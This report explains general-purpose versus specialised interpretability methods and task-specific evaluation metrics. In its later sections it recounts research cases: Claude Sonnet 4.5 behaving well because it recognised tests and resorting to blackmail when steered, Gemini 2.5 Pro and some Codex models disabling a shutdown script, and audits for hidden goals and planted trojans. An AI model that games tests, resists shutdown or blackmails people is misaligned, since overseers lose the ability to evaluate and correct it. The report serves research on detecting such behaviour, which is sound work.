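# General-purpose or specialised interpretability methods, and what task-specific evaluations show

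## What makes an interpretability method general or specialised

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain why a model produces the outputs it does. Explanations are hard to find because developers design a training process that sets billions of numbers inside a neural network, rather than writing a modern model's abilities by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. Researchers have built many tools to improve this understanding. Some answer only one question, so a new question requires a new tool, while others accept whatever question the user asks.

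The difference between general and specialised methods is easiest to see with an example. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a story about a quarrel, says the storyteller seems to be in the wrong, and asks for the chatbot's opinion. The chatbot agrees. It may have judged the story on its merits, or it may have agreed because the user had already taken a side, which researchers call sycophancy. The reply reads the same either way, and the reasoning that many models write out before answering (the chain of thought, or CoT) may never mention the user's remark.

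*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, published by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues in March 2026, includes nine tasks with checkable answers, one of which is to tell whether a model's response is sycophantic. The researchers took stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and kept those with more than 50 votes and over 80% agreement. A model judged each story 50 times after a neutral prompt and 50 times after a prompt in which the user stated a view. The switch rate is how much more often the model sided with the user after seeing the user's view. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it agreed with the user, the story's switch rate was above 30%, and the model had rarely given that answer after the neutral prompt. They counted a response as independent if it matched the model's usual neutral answer and the switch rate was below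 5%.

The label records only whether the remark changed the model's answers on that story, so a model that was unsure and was swayed by the remark would get the same label as one that was flattering the user. Ivanova and colleagues raise this concern about their own data.

### Four ways to answer the question

The oldest of the four tools is the probe. While a model reads text, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are the activations. A linear probe takes one such list and computes

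$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is an equally long list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds $b$. A score above some cut-off means "sycophantic". Training consists of finding the $w$ and $b$ that best separate examples whose labels are already known, usually by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns the score into a probability. The labels are the expensive part. For the sycophancy task Ivanova and colleagues had 6,456 labelled responses to 181 stories for training, and another 1,408 for choosing settings.

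A probe could plausibly distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) traces both through the layers of a model and finds them hard to tell apart in the early layers. Their directions in activation space diverge from about layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine similarity is about 0.07, which means they are nearly at right angles. However, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes, a probe tests whether information is present, not whether the model uses it.

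An LLM monitor is a large language model that reads the chain of thought, not the activations, and judges it from a written instruction. Ivanova and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, giving it either a task description alone (zero-shot) or a description with a few labelled examples (few-shot). It returned either a yes or no, or a score from 0 to 100. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) instead gets a graded answer by prompting the monitor for a 1 or a 0 and using the probability it assigns to the 1.

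With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the preparation comes before anyone has a question. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In the formulation that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out, it first encodes the activations and then decodes them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

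$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

- $x$ is the list of activations, as before, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it.
- $z$ is the list of features. It can be much longer than $x$, but most of its entries are zero for any given input.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the tables of weights for encoding and decoding; $b_{\text{pre}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constants that training also sets.
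- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts.

A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest features, setting the rest to zero. Neither version uses labels, and training does not name the features. To describe a feature, researchers usually show a language model texts on which it is strongly active, alongside texts on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. To use an SAE on the sycophancy question, an analyst would look at which features are active while the model agrees with the user and search their descriptions for something like flattery, though the dictionary may not contain such a feature.

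The newest of the four is the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations into reserved slots in the oracle's prompt, followed by an ordinary question. For example, an analyst could ask whether the assistant holds the view it has just expressed. This requires access to the model's activations and an oracle already trained to read them, but no sycophancy labels or search through a dictionary.

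### Where the line falls

Ivanova and colleagues classify methods by supervision, meaning the information about right answers that someone has to supply. They call a method general if it works without supervision specific to the task, and narrow if it comes out of training for that task. This report uses "specialised" in place of "narrow". *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, a workshop paper with five overlapping tasks, uses the terms "off-the-shelf" and "artisanal" instead.

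A method is more general when it needs less supervision for each new question, even if it needs more in total. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on roughly a million examples, over 150 times as many as the sycophancy probe had. The oracle is still the more general method, because a new question only has to be typed in as a sentence, while a new probe needs a fresh set of labels.

Few methods are purely general or purely specialised. Even a zero-shot monitor can involve some supervision. If it returns a score from 0 to 100, it needs a cut-off for what counts as a yes, and Ivanova and colleagues chose theirs using labelled data. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts by hand for each setting in their secret-keeping tests and kept whichever did better on validation data. Few-shot monitors need some examples, and developers can go further and train the monitor itself. The datasets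 in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* include 50,000 synthetic conversations labelled for whether the user seeks help with causing chemical harm, and a monitor trained on these has much in common with a probe.

SAEs are hard to classify as general or specialised. Training one takes no labels, so the dictionary is general, but using it takes work that researchers must repeat for each purpose. This is clearest in steering, where a researcher chooses features and turns them up or down while the model runs to change its behaviour. Researchers usually pick the features whose activity correlates best with the behaviour, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds this suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues for choosing features by their effect on the model's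 output, because the inputs on which a feature is active are poor predictors of how well it steers.

Each feature needs its own steering strength, which researchers currently find by trying a range of values. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether the geometry of the dictionary could replace this search. Features with many close neighbours differed from isolated ones in how much steering they required, but the rank correlation was at most 0.546 in absolute value. On one of the models, geometry could predict whether a feature would respond at all, but not how much steering the responsive features needed. Researchers therefore still have to tune the strength for each feature. If analysts instead train a classifier on the SAE's features, as Ivanova and colleagues did for what they call an SAE probe, they again need a full set of labels, and the result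 is a specialised method with a general component.

The word "probe" is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean either the training procedure, which people usually have in mind when they call probes general, or a trained probe, which is specialised. The procedure for training a linear probe is about as general as anything in the field. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies it to two-step factual questions, questions with a planted hint, and integer multiplication. But each task needs different labels. The labels for the hint task come from comparing the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer with and without the hint, so they can't be used for multiplication. The definition above applies to the trained probe.

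Sharkey and colleagues describe an older division similar to this one. Some research splits a network into parts and then works out what each part does, which "identifies the roles of network components". Other research starts from a concept and looks for the parts that match it, which "identifies network components for given roles". SAEs belong to the first approach and probes to the second. The parallel is helpful but inexact, because Sharkey and colleagues sort methods by where the search begins, and their scheme has no place for an LLM monitor, which never looks inside the network.

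### The method and its test are separate choices

How widely an interpretability method applies is a separate decision from how specific its test should be. People arguing about interpretability often treat a demand for concrete tests as a demand for narrow tools. General and specialised methods have each been evaluated with both broad and specific tests.

| | Test on a question with a known answer | Test tied to no particular question |
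|---|---|---|
| **General method** | Karvonen and colleagues ask an activation oracle for a secret word that another model hints at but never states. | Researchers rate an SAE by how well the written descriptions of its features match the texts on which those features are active, a procedure that Peng and colleagues describe. |
| **Specialised method** | Ivanova and colleagues score a sycophancy probe on labelled responses that it did not see in training. | *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* measures the angle between the directions for two kinds of agreement, which anyone could do for any pair of directions. |

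The evaluations in the right-hand column take less work, since nobody has to establish a right answer. It is also easier to score well on them without learning anything useful. An SAE could score very well on its feature descriptions and still have no feature that bears on whether a model is flattering its user.

Ivanova and colleagues separate the choice of tests from the choice of methods. All their tests are specific, but they most hope to see general methods that also work on unfamiliar data. They tried to avoid tasks that a general LLM monitor could already solve. They were less concerned about tasks that a probe could solve perfectly, because someone could still build a general method to solve them.

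### How the tests keep score

A specialised method learns from examples and may learn the wrong thing from them, so researchers test it in two ways. The in-distribution test uses new cases of the same kind as the training data. In the sycophancy task, these are more stories about moral quarrels from the same forum, and no story appears in both training and test. The out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of case. For sycophancy, the model judges whether Reddit comments are sarcastic, again with and without a user's stated opinion, and the probe must apply what it learned from the moral quarrels. For two other tasks, Ivanova and colleagues instead kept one test set of maths and logic puzzles and changed the training data.

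*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives an example of what the first test can miss. To test whether a model represents deductive and inductive reasoning differently, researchers commonly take the deductive problems from one benchmark and the inductive problems from another. A probe can then separate the two perfectly by their benchmarks' layouts. New problems from the same benchmarks would not expose the mistake, because they share those layouts. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a later paper with nine tasks of this kind, concentrates on out-of-distribution results because in-distribution ones often reflect such shortcuts.

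The distinction matters much less for a general method. A zero-shot monitor that answers yes or no is not trained on the forum stories, so the sarcastic comments are no further from its training data than the stories are. The distinction matters again only when someone uses labelled data, for instance to choose the monitor's cut-off or examples from the stories.

The next matter is how to turn right and wrong answers into a number. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, can flatter a method that leans one way. Ivanova and colleagues instead report g-mean², which for a yes-or-no question is

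$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the method flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of real negatives that it does not flag. For the sycophancy task, they adjust TPR to account for responses that would have agreed with the user anyway. They prefer TPR and TNR to the more familiar F1 score because F1 ignores true negatives.

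If a monitor flags 95 of 100 sycophantic responses but clears only 9 of 100 independent ones, it is right in 104 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 52%. Its g-mean² is 0.95 × 0.09, or about 0.09. The g-mean² is the fairer description because the monitor flags 186 of the 200 responses, which gives the analyst almost no information about which ones are sycophantic. Ivanova and colleagues found a similar bias when they asked monitors whether a model was about to stop reasoning. On out-of-distribution data, the monitors that gave scores flagged 93% of cases, although the true share was half.

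A method that randomly answers yes with probability $p$ has a TPR of $p$ and a TNR of $1 - p$. Its g-mean² is the product $p(1 - p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. This is the chance level, and a method that gives the same answer nearly every time can score well below it. A method that is right 70% of the time on both positive and negative cases scores 0.49, which readers used to accuracies could mistake for failure.

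Because g-mean² depends on the cut-off, Ivanova and colleagues also report AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A monitor that gave every sycophantic response a 90 and every independent response an 80 would have an AUC of 1, but with a cut-off of 50 it would flag everything, and its g-mean² would be 0. Ivanova and colleagues set the probes' cut-offs on validation data and kept them fixed for both tests. If a probe's scores all rise on unfamiliar data, its g-mean² can therefore fall sharply while its AUC stays the same. The probe may still have found a real signal and need only a new cut-off, but setting one requires labelled examples of the new kind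 of data.

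## The case for specialised methods

People rarely need to understand a model in general. A hospital may want to know whether a model would send the wrong patients to the back of the queue. A company about to release a chatbot may want to know whether the chatbot behaves well only when it recognises a test. A tool that helps with one of these questions may be useless for the other. Supporters of specialised methods conclude that researchers should pick a question first, then find or build the best method for answering it.

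This argument developed over about ten years. Most of the researchers who shaped it wanted to test methods on specific questions, but did not argue for building methods for such questions.

### One word for several aims

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He found that they wanted interpretable models for different reasons. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model, while others wanted clues about causes in the outside world. Others wanted models to keep working in new conditions, give useful information to a human decision-maker, or make fair decisions. He concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept".

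Lipton did find that these aims all involve something the usual score for a model leaves out. That score compares the model's predictions with the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an explanation must care about something more, and what that is differs from person to person.

One of his examples is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which was correct for the hospital records it was trained on, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would get less care and the prediction would no longer hold. A doctor using the model this way needs to know about the asthma rule, even though a statistician who only wants to predict deaths in similar records does not.

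The properties that people call interpretability can also conflict. Researchers understand well how linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a probe does, are trained, and can prove that training will reach a single solution. Deep neural networks offer no such guarantee. But to match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs so heavily processed that it is hard to say what each one means.

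Lipton asked researchers to say which definition of interpretability they were using. He said that researchers who explain a model's predictions after the fact should "fix a clear objective" and show that the explanations achieve it. He also warned that explanations designed to satisfy people could be plausible but wrong. His advice concerns how researchers should support their claims. It doesn't require a different method for each objective, because a single method could in principle meet several.

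### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out how researchers could supply that evidence. They distinguished three levels of evaluation, which run from the most closely tied to a real task to the most general:

- Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task. For a system that helps with diagnosis, as *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes, doctors would make diagnoses with its help, and researchers would compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.
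- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives three examples. In a binary forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they use an explanation to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a formal measure that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as the size of a decision tree, and compute it.

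The third level requires the fewest resources. It includes reconstruction error and sparsity, the scores that researchers usually report for sparse autoencoders. The first level requires a lot of resources, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, found that researchers rarely used it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim held that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution", so they did not want everyone to work at the first level. Someone who claims to help astronomers classify stars should show that the system classifies stars correctly, while someone who proposes a core method should show that it works on a variety of benchmarks. General methods are therefore legitimate in their scheme, but they have to pass more tests than specialised ones.

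They also suggested a way to find out how far results carry over from one task to another. Researchers would fill in a large table with a row for each real-world task, a column for each method, and the method's performance in each cell. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) describes their hypothesis that a smaller number of hidden factors could explain the table. One simple way to write this is

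$$P_{ij} \approx \sum_k t_{ik}\, m_{kj}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the performance of method $j$ on task $i$, $t_{ik}$ is how much the task requires property $k$, and $m_{kj}$ is how much of that property the method provides. One such property might be whether an explanation covers a single prediction or the whole model. Another might be how much expertise it assumes in the user. If a few properties were enough, a method's results on some tasks would predict its results on others, and researchers could build for a type of need. If every task turned out to need its own properties, they would have to test each one separately, and the case for specialised methods would be stronger.

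### Methods as diagnostic instruments

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared interpretability methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone, and a heart-rate monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm. Neither gives a broad understanding of the patient's health, but each is useful "if applied properly to a well-scoped problem". Chen and colleagues wanted researchers to think of interpretability methods in the same way, and to treat existing ones as only potential diagnostics until someone had tested them rigorously.

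Chen and colleagues' proposal depends on the difference between a technical objective and a target use case. A technical objective describes what a method computes, such as how much each part of an image affected a prediction, or the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A target use case is a real problem, stated precisely enough to test. They thought researchers tended to optimise for narrow technical objectives and then claim that their methods served broad purposes such as "debugging" or "trust".

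They illustrated the alternative with a hypothetical data scientist who wants to debug a model that recognises objects in photographs. "Debugging" is too vague to test, so she and a researcher narrow it down. She worries that the model reports a tennis racket whenever a photograph contains a person, whether or not it also contains a racket. The two therefore define the use case as detecting whether a model relies on one object to recognise another that often appears beside it.

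Before turning to interpretability, the pair should check that ordinary tools are not enough. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people making decisions with AI help, in which simply showing the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanation methods. If ordinary tools fail, the pair chooses candidate methods and tests them in stages:

1. They check that each method is faithful, meaning that it correctly computes what it claims to compute.
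2. They create some datasets in which the two objects tend to appear together and others in which they do not. This lets them establish which models have learned the bad habit, and they measure whether the explanations point to the wrong object in those models.
3. They give the explanations to data scientists and count how often they identify the flawed models.

The second stage, which Chen and colleagues call simulation evaluation, adds to the three levels above because it needs no human participants, like a functionally grounded evaluation, but still addresses the question the user wants answered. The sycophancy task that Ivanova and colleagues built is a similar test.

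Chen and colleagues also suggested checking whether the cheap scores from the first stage predict success in the later ones. If so, researchers can use them to rule out weak methods before paying for a human study. But the tennis example is still a proposal, and Chen and colleagues give no results showing that methods chosen this way work better.

### An engineer's complaint

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made a similar criticism from an engineer's standpoint. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), he said interpretability was good for "finding bugs and guiding the fixing of these bugs", but complained that researchers seldom checked whether their methods could do this.

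To get an unbiased sample, Casper searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, for titles containing the word "interpretability". He found four, and judged that none evaluated its methods in a way engineers would find very compelling. One paper presented maps of the image regions that mattered to a vision model and, based on looking at examples, described them as obviously better than earlier maps. Another measured the quality of its maps, but compared them only with a random baseline and did not connect them to a practical use. A third studied which training examples had influenced a model, without baselines or benchmarks. The last introduced a formal language for describing models, and tested only how long it took to check statements in that language.

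Four papers from one conference, judged by one critic, cannot establish how common the problem was, although searching by title did stop Casper from picking the weakest papers he could find. He also acknowledged that the formal language was a theoretical contribution and was not intended to introduce a tool.

He explained his standard with an imaginary neuron in a vision model. Suppose a researcher produces a picture of what activates the neuron, and it looks like a dog. The researcher can then hypothesise that the neuron detects dogs. Finding that it responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs supports the hypothesis, but the neuron could still be doing something more complicated. The evidence is much better if removing the neuron leaves the model unable to recognise dogs, including in unfamiliar kinds of picture, without making it worse at anything else. The researcher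 has then used the interpretation to change the model in a predictable way.

Casper and his co-authors built a benchmark of this kind. They planted 12 trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in a vision model and tested nine tools for producing images that might reveal them. People then used the images to try to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better tools, people chose the right answer less than half the time on average. Combining all nine tools gave the best results. Casper wanted researchers to develop methods they could use together, and he valued interpretability partly because it might offer open-ended ways to examine a model.

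### Google DeepMind's pragmatic procedure

The most detailed recent statement of the case is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, whose members include Neel Nanda. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible, but gave this up as its main goal because progress had been disappointing and newer models behaved in ways worth studying directly. The team names Casper and Kim among its influences. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on this kind of research.

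The team's priority is to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well. It wants its research to pay off within about ten years. Researchers who expect AGI much later would feel less urgency, but the team thinks they would still benefit from frequent tests against reality. For a project with a definite aim, the procedure has four steps:

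1. Start from the goal. The team chooses a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test.
2. Choose a proxy task that researchers can measure now. For this North Star, they could take a current model that behaves differently in tests and try to suppress the difference. A good proxy task is one where success would make them more confident of progress towards the North Star.
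3. Try the simplest tools first. These include changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering and training a probe.
4. Design a new method only when those tools have failed. Researchers should find out why they failed, try to fix the problem, and compare the new method with the old ones.

The team also allows for projects that begin with curiosity, but suggests a time limit, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that could confirm the findings. It warns that a method can do well on a proxy task by exploiting the task's quirks, so researchers should keep checking the proxy against the goal.

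This procedure is partly a response to the team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it spent much of 2024 working on. At first, the team judged progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls the attitude as "this is a number and we can try to do better on this". Reconstruction improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more by trying SAEs on tasks. SAEs were good at generating unexpected hypotheses, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

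### Two cases with different kinds of tool

The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. By the team's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. The result was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

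Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering. The researchers took a pair of prompts, one suggesting that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user, and subtracted the activations for the second from those for the first. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the model's activations as it ran. In symbols,

$$v = x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{real}}, \qquad x' = x - \alpha v$$

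where $x'$ is the altered list of activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. With this change, the model misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than the simple vector, despite years of work on them across the field.

The vector is a specialised tool because it captures one concept, for which someone had to supply labelled examples. But a single pair of prompts was enough, whereas the sycophancy probe of Ivanova and colleagues needed thousands of labelled responses. When a specialised method needs so few examples, there is little reason to prefer a general method that performs no better.

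The model's true rate of misaligned behaviour could be higher than 8%, because steering only partly solved the problem. It could also be lower, because the vector might contain other concepts related to misalignment, and subtracting them could cause bad behaviour the model would not otherwise have shown. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here but says researchers need to check for it.

The Sonnet work also began less systematically than the four steps suggest. Lindsey's team steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use, to see what would happen, and it resorted to blackmail more often. Lindsey told Google DeepMind that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. In this project, choosing whichever vector produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because the team wanted to measure the rate of misbehaviour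 accurately. The case is therefore good evidence that a simple specialised tool can help with a real problem, but weaker evidence that researchers should choose a proxy task at the start.

In the second case, the DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that if it asked for the next one, it would be shut down before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did, even after being told to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign that the model was trying to preserve itself.

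The researchers first read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritised the problems. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. The research organisation Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

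Trying simple tools first led to a specialised tool for Sonnet and a general one, reading the chain of thought, for Gemini. The team asks that a method be no more complicated than the task requires. It would welcome even a very complicated method, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, if that method demonstrably worked on an important task.

### From testing to building

Put together, the argument for specialised methods runs as follows:

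1. People ask different questions about models, and a method that answers one question well may answer another badly.
2. Scores that are not tied to any question do not reliably show which questions a method can answer.
3. Researchers should therefore test methods on the questions that people want answered.
4. When researchers know the question in advance, a tool that has learned from examples of the right answer usually does better than a tool that has not.
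5. Some questions are important enough, or the examples cheap enough, to make building such a tool worthwhile.
6. For those questions, researchers should therefore build specialised tools.

The first three lines are compatible with using general methods for everything, because a general method might perform best on every test. The case for building specialised tools also needs the claims about performance and the data required. Both depend on the question, and the data required can range from two prompts to thousands of labels.

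Many researchers who argued for better tests do not argue for building specialised tools. Lipton asks for clear objectives and evidence, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accept general methods that perform well on many benchmarks. Four years later, Kim (2021) told students in the tutorial *Interpretability* that "focusing on more methods is not what we need". Casper wants tests of practical usefulness in order to improve a shared toolbox.

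Chen and colleagues come closer to arguing for specialised methods, because they match each method to a use case. But their procedure applies to existing methods as well as new ones. They also write that, although researchers can test whether a method reveals a particular kind of bug, it is "not so obvious how to optimize" a method to pass that test. This is less of a problem for a probe, which learns directly from labelled answers, than for the methods Chen and colleagues had in mind, which produce explanations for a person to interpret.

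*Explanation from Specification* goes beyond testing methods to designing them. It proposes finding out what kind of explanation a task requires and using that to guide the design of the algorithm. It doesn't call for a new method for every question, since two tasks with the same requirements could share an algorithm.

When a question is already clear, Google DeepMind's team writes, "you are better served by constructing a dataset to help you investigate it" than by using an SAE. The team also describes a project that aimed to control what a model learns when every training example contains a misleading cue, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, the researchers designed a new method for the task, which during training removes the parts of the activations that correspond to the unwanted concept. Researchers who use it still have to identify the concept they want to remove,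 but they can apply the same procedure to other concepts.

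## The case for general-purpose methods

The first argument for general-purpose methods is that people checking a model often don't know which concept to look for, yet they must choose one before they can train a probe to detect it or remove it from what the model learns. Supporters also argue that building a new tool for every question takes too much work, that tools trained on varied data may keep improving with scale, and that a deep theory of how models work will have uses nobody can predict. Different researchers make these four arguments, and any one could be right even if the others were wrong.

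### Looking for a problem without examples of it

Ivanova and colleagues could label thousands of responses for their sycophancy probe because researchers already knew that models sometimes side with their users. An auditor looking for unknown problems in a new model does not know what to label and so cannot train a probe.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes this argument despite its preference for simple tools, and counts "unsupervised discovery" (finding things nobody thought to look for) among the field's strengths. In one of its examples, researchers used an SAE to find that a language model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. Steering with this representation affected whether the model said "I don't know". The team says there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with this phrase, but considers this one more interesting because the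 researchers found it without searching for anything related to refusing to answer.

An auditor who suspects a hidden goal can ask an activation oracle or an LLM monitor about it, even if they have never seen the model act on it. If they have no particular suspicion, they can ask a very broad question or look through an SAE's active features for anything unusual.

Researchers can test how well tools do this. In a study by Marks and colleagues that the Google DeepMind team cites, one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and a second group, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. Because the first group knew the answer, it could check the second group's findings.

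The argument applies mainly to the early part of an investigation. Once auditors have found something suspicious, they can collect examples of it and build a specialised tool. They also need to confirm the finding by experiment, because without labelled examples they cannot tell how often the general tool is wrong.

The lack of labels also helps explain why Ivanova and colleagues hope above all for general methods, although specialised classifiers often did best on their tests. Researchers need labels to mark any test with a known answer, and anyone with enough labels can also train a classifier. Such tests therefore favour specialised methods and leave out the questions for which nobody has labels. A general method that did well on all nine tasks without using the labels would offer some hope for those questions, which a successful sycophancy probe would not.

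### The cost of another question

Even when auditors know what to ask, they may not have time to build a tool for every question. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt of the AI research organisation Transluce proposes that developers train one assistant on a large amount of data and then ask it their questions. He doesn't calculate the effort involved, but a few invented figures illustrate why training once is attractive.

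Suppose a general tool takes $G$ hours to build and another $g$ hours for each question. A specialised tool takes $s$ hours per question, which includes collecting labels, training and testing. After $n$ questions the totals are

$$C_{\text{general}} = G + gn, \qquad C_{\text{specialised}} = sn$$

and they are equal when

$$n = \frac{G}{s - g}$$

With $G = 100$, $g = 1$ and $s = 11$, this happens after 10 questions, when both approaches have taken 110 hours. After 30 questions the general tool has taken 130 hours and the specialised tools have taken 330.

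The result depends heavily on how hard the specialised tools are to build. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed only one pair of prompts. If a specialised tool took 2 hours per question, the general tool would break even after 100 questions. If the specialised tool took 1 hour, the general tool would never break even.

These sums assume that both tools are equally accurate. Suppose instead that the general tool gives the wrong answer to 30% of questions and the specialised tools to 10%, and that each wrong answer costs $L$ hours. The general tool's extra errors then cost $0.2L$ hours per question on average. With error rates $e_g$ and $e_s$, the break-even point becomes

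$$n = \frac{G}{(s - g) - (e_g - e_s)L}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer | Extra cost of errors per question | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0 hours | 10 |
| 20 hours | 4 hours | 17 |
| 40 hours | 8 hours | 50 |
| 50 hours or more | 10 hours or more | never |

If each extra error wastes 50 hours, the errors take up as much time as the general tool saves, so asking more questions doesn't help. An error that wastes an afternoon is well below this limit, but one that leads to the release of a dangerous model could do far more harm than 50 lost hours.

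An auditor could also use the general tool on every question and build specialised tools only for the most important ones. If 30% of the questions needed a specialised tool, the average question would take $1 + 0.3 \times 11 = 4.3$ hours, and this approach would start to save time over an all-specialised one after about 15 questions. The auditor would still get the accuracy of specialised tools where errors matter most.

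Tools also cost money to run on each new case. A linear probe takes far less computation to run than an LLM monitor, so a company that wants to check every chatbot reply for one property may save money with a probe, even if the probe took a long time to build.

Developers may also have to repeat the work of building a general tool, because they keep releasing new models. Steinhardt describes an assistant that understands "a given AI model", so a new model would need a new assistant, or at least more training for the existing one.

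Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, gives some evidence on what different models have in common. Attention heads control how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones, and Trott looked for heads that concentrate on the token immediately before. He examined four sizes of the Pythia model, with nine versions of each size trained from different random seeds. In all of them, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing, especially between sizes.

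A probe's weights correspond to particular positions in one model's activations, so they will usually be meaningless for another model, even if both models represent sycophancy. Activation oracles have the same problem, but an LLM monitor doesn't, because it reads text. A general tool that reads activations may therefore need to save as much work as it requires on each model before the developer replaces that model.

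The specialised tool's labels may not apply to a new model either. The sycophancy labels depend on how often one particular model changed its answers, so a new model would have to judge each story 100 times to produce new labels.

### Learning from more varied data

Language models became able to do many tasks without separate training for each, largely because developers trained bigger models on more data. If interpretability tools improve in the same way, a general tool that performs worse than a probe today might outperform it later.

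An early step in this direction was *LatentQA* (2024), in which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how this works:

1. An existing language model writes a control prompt, which is meant to give the target model some attribute. For example, it might tell the target to speak like a pirate. The language model also writes a question about this attribute, and the answer.
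2. The target model reads the control prompt, and researchers record its activations.
3. The researchers train a second language model to produce the answer from the activations and the question.

In the usual notation for this kind of training, the second model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(a \mid h, q)$$

where $h$ is the activations, $q$ is the question and $a$ is the answer. The loss is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. People do not have to label the examples by hand, so researchers can produce a great many of them.

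The main reservation in the survey is about how far such a model can generalise beyond its training data. Karvonen and colleagues add that researchers had trained these models only for narrow tasks, such as describing SAE features or a model's beliefs about its user, and had tested them on the same kinds of task. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on more varied data and tested them on tasks very different from those in training.

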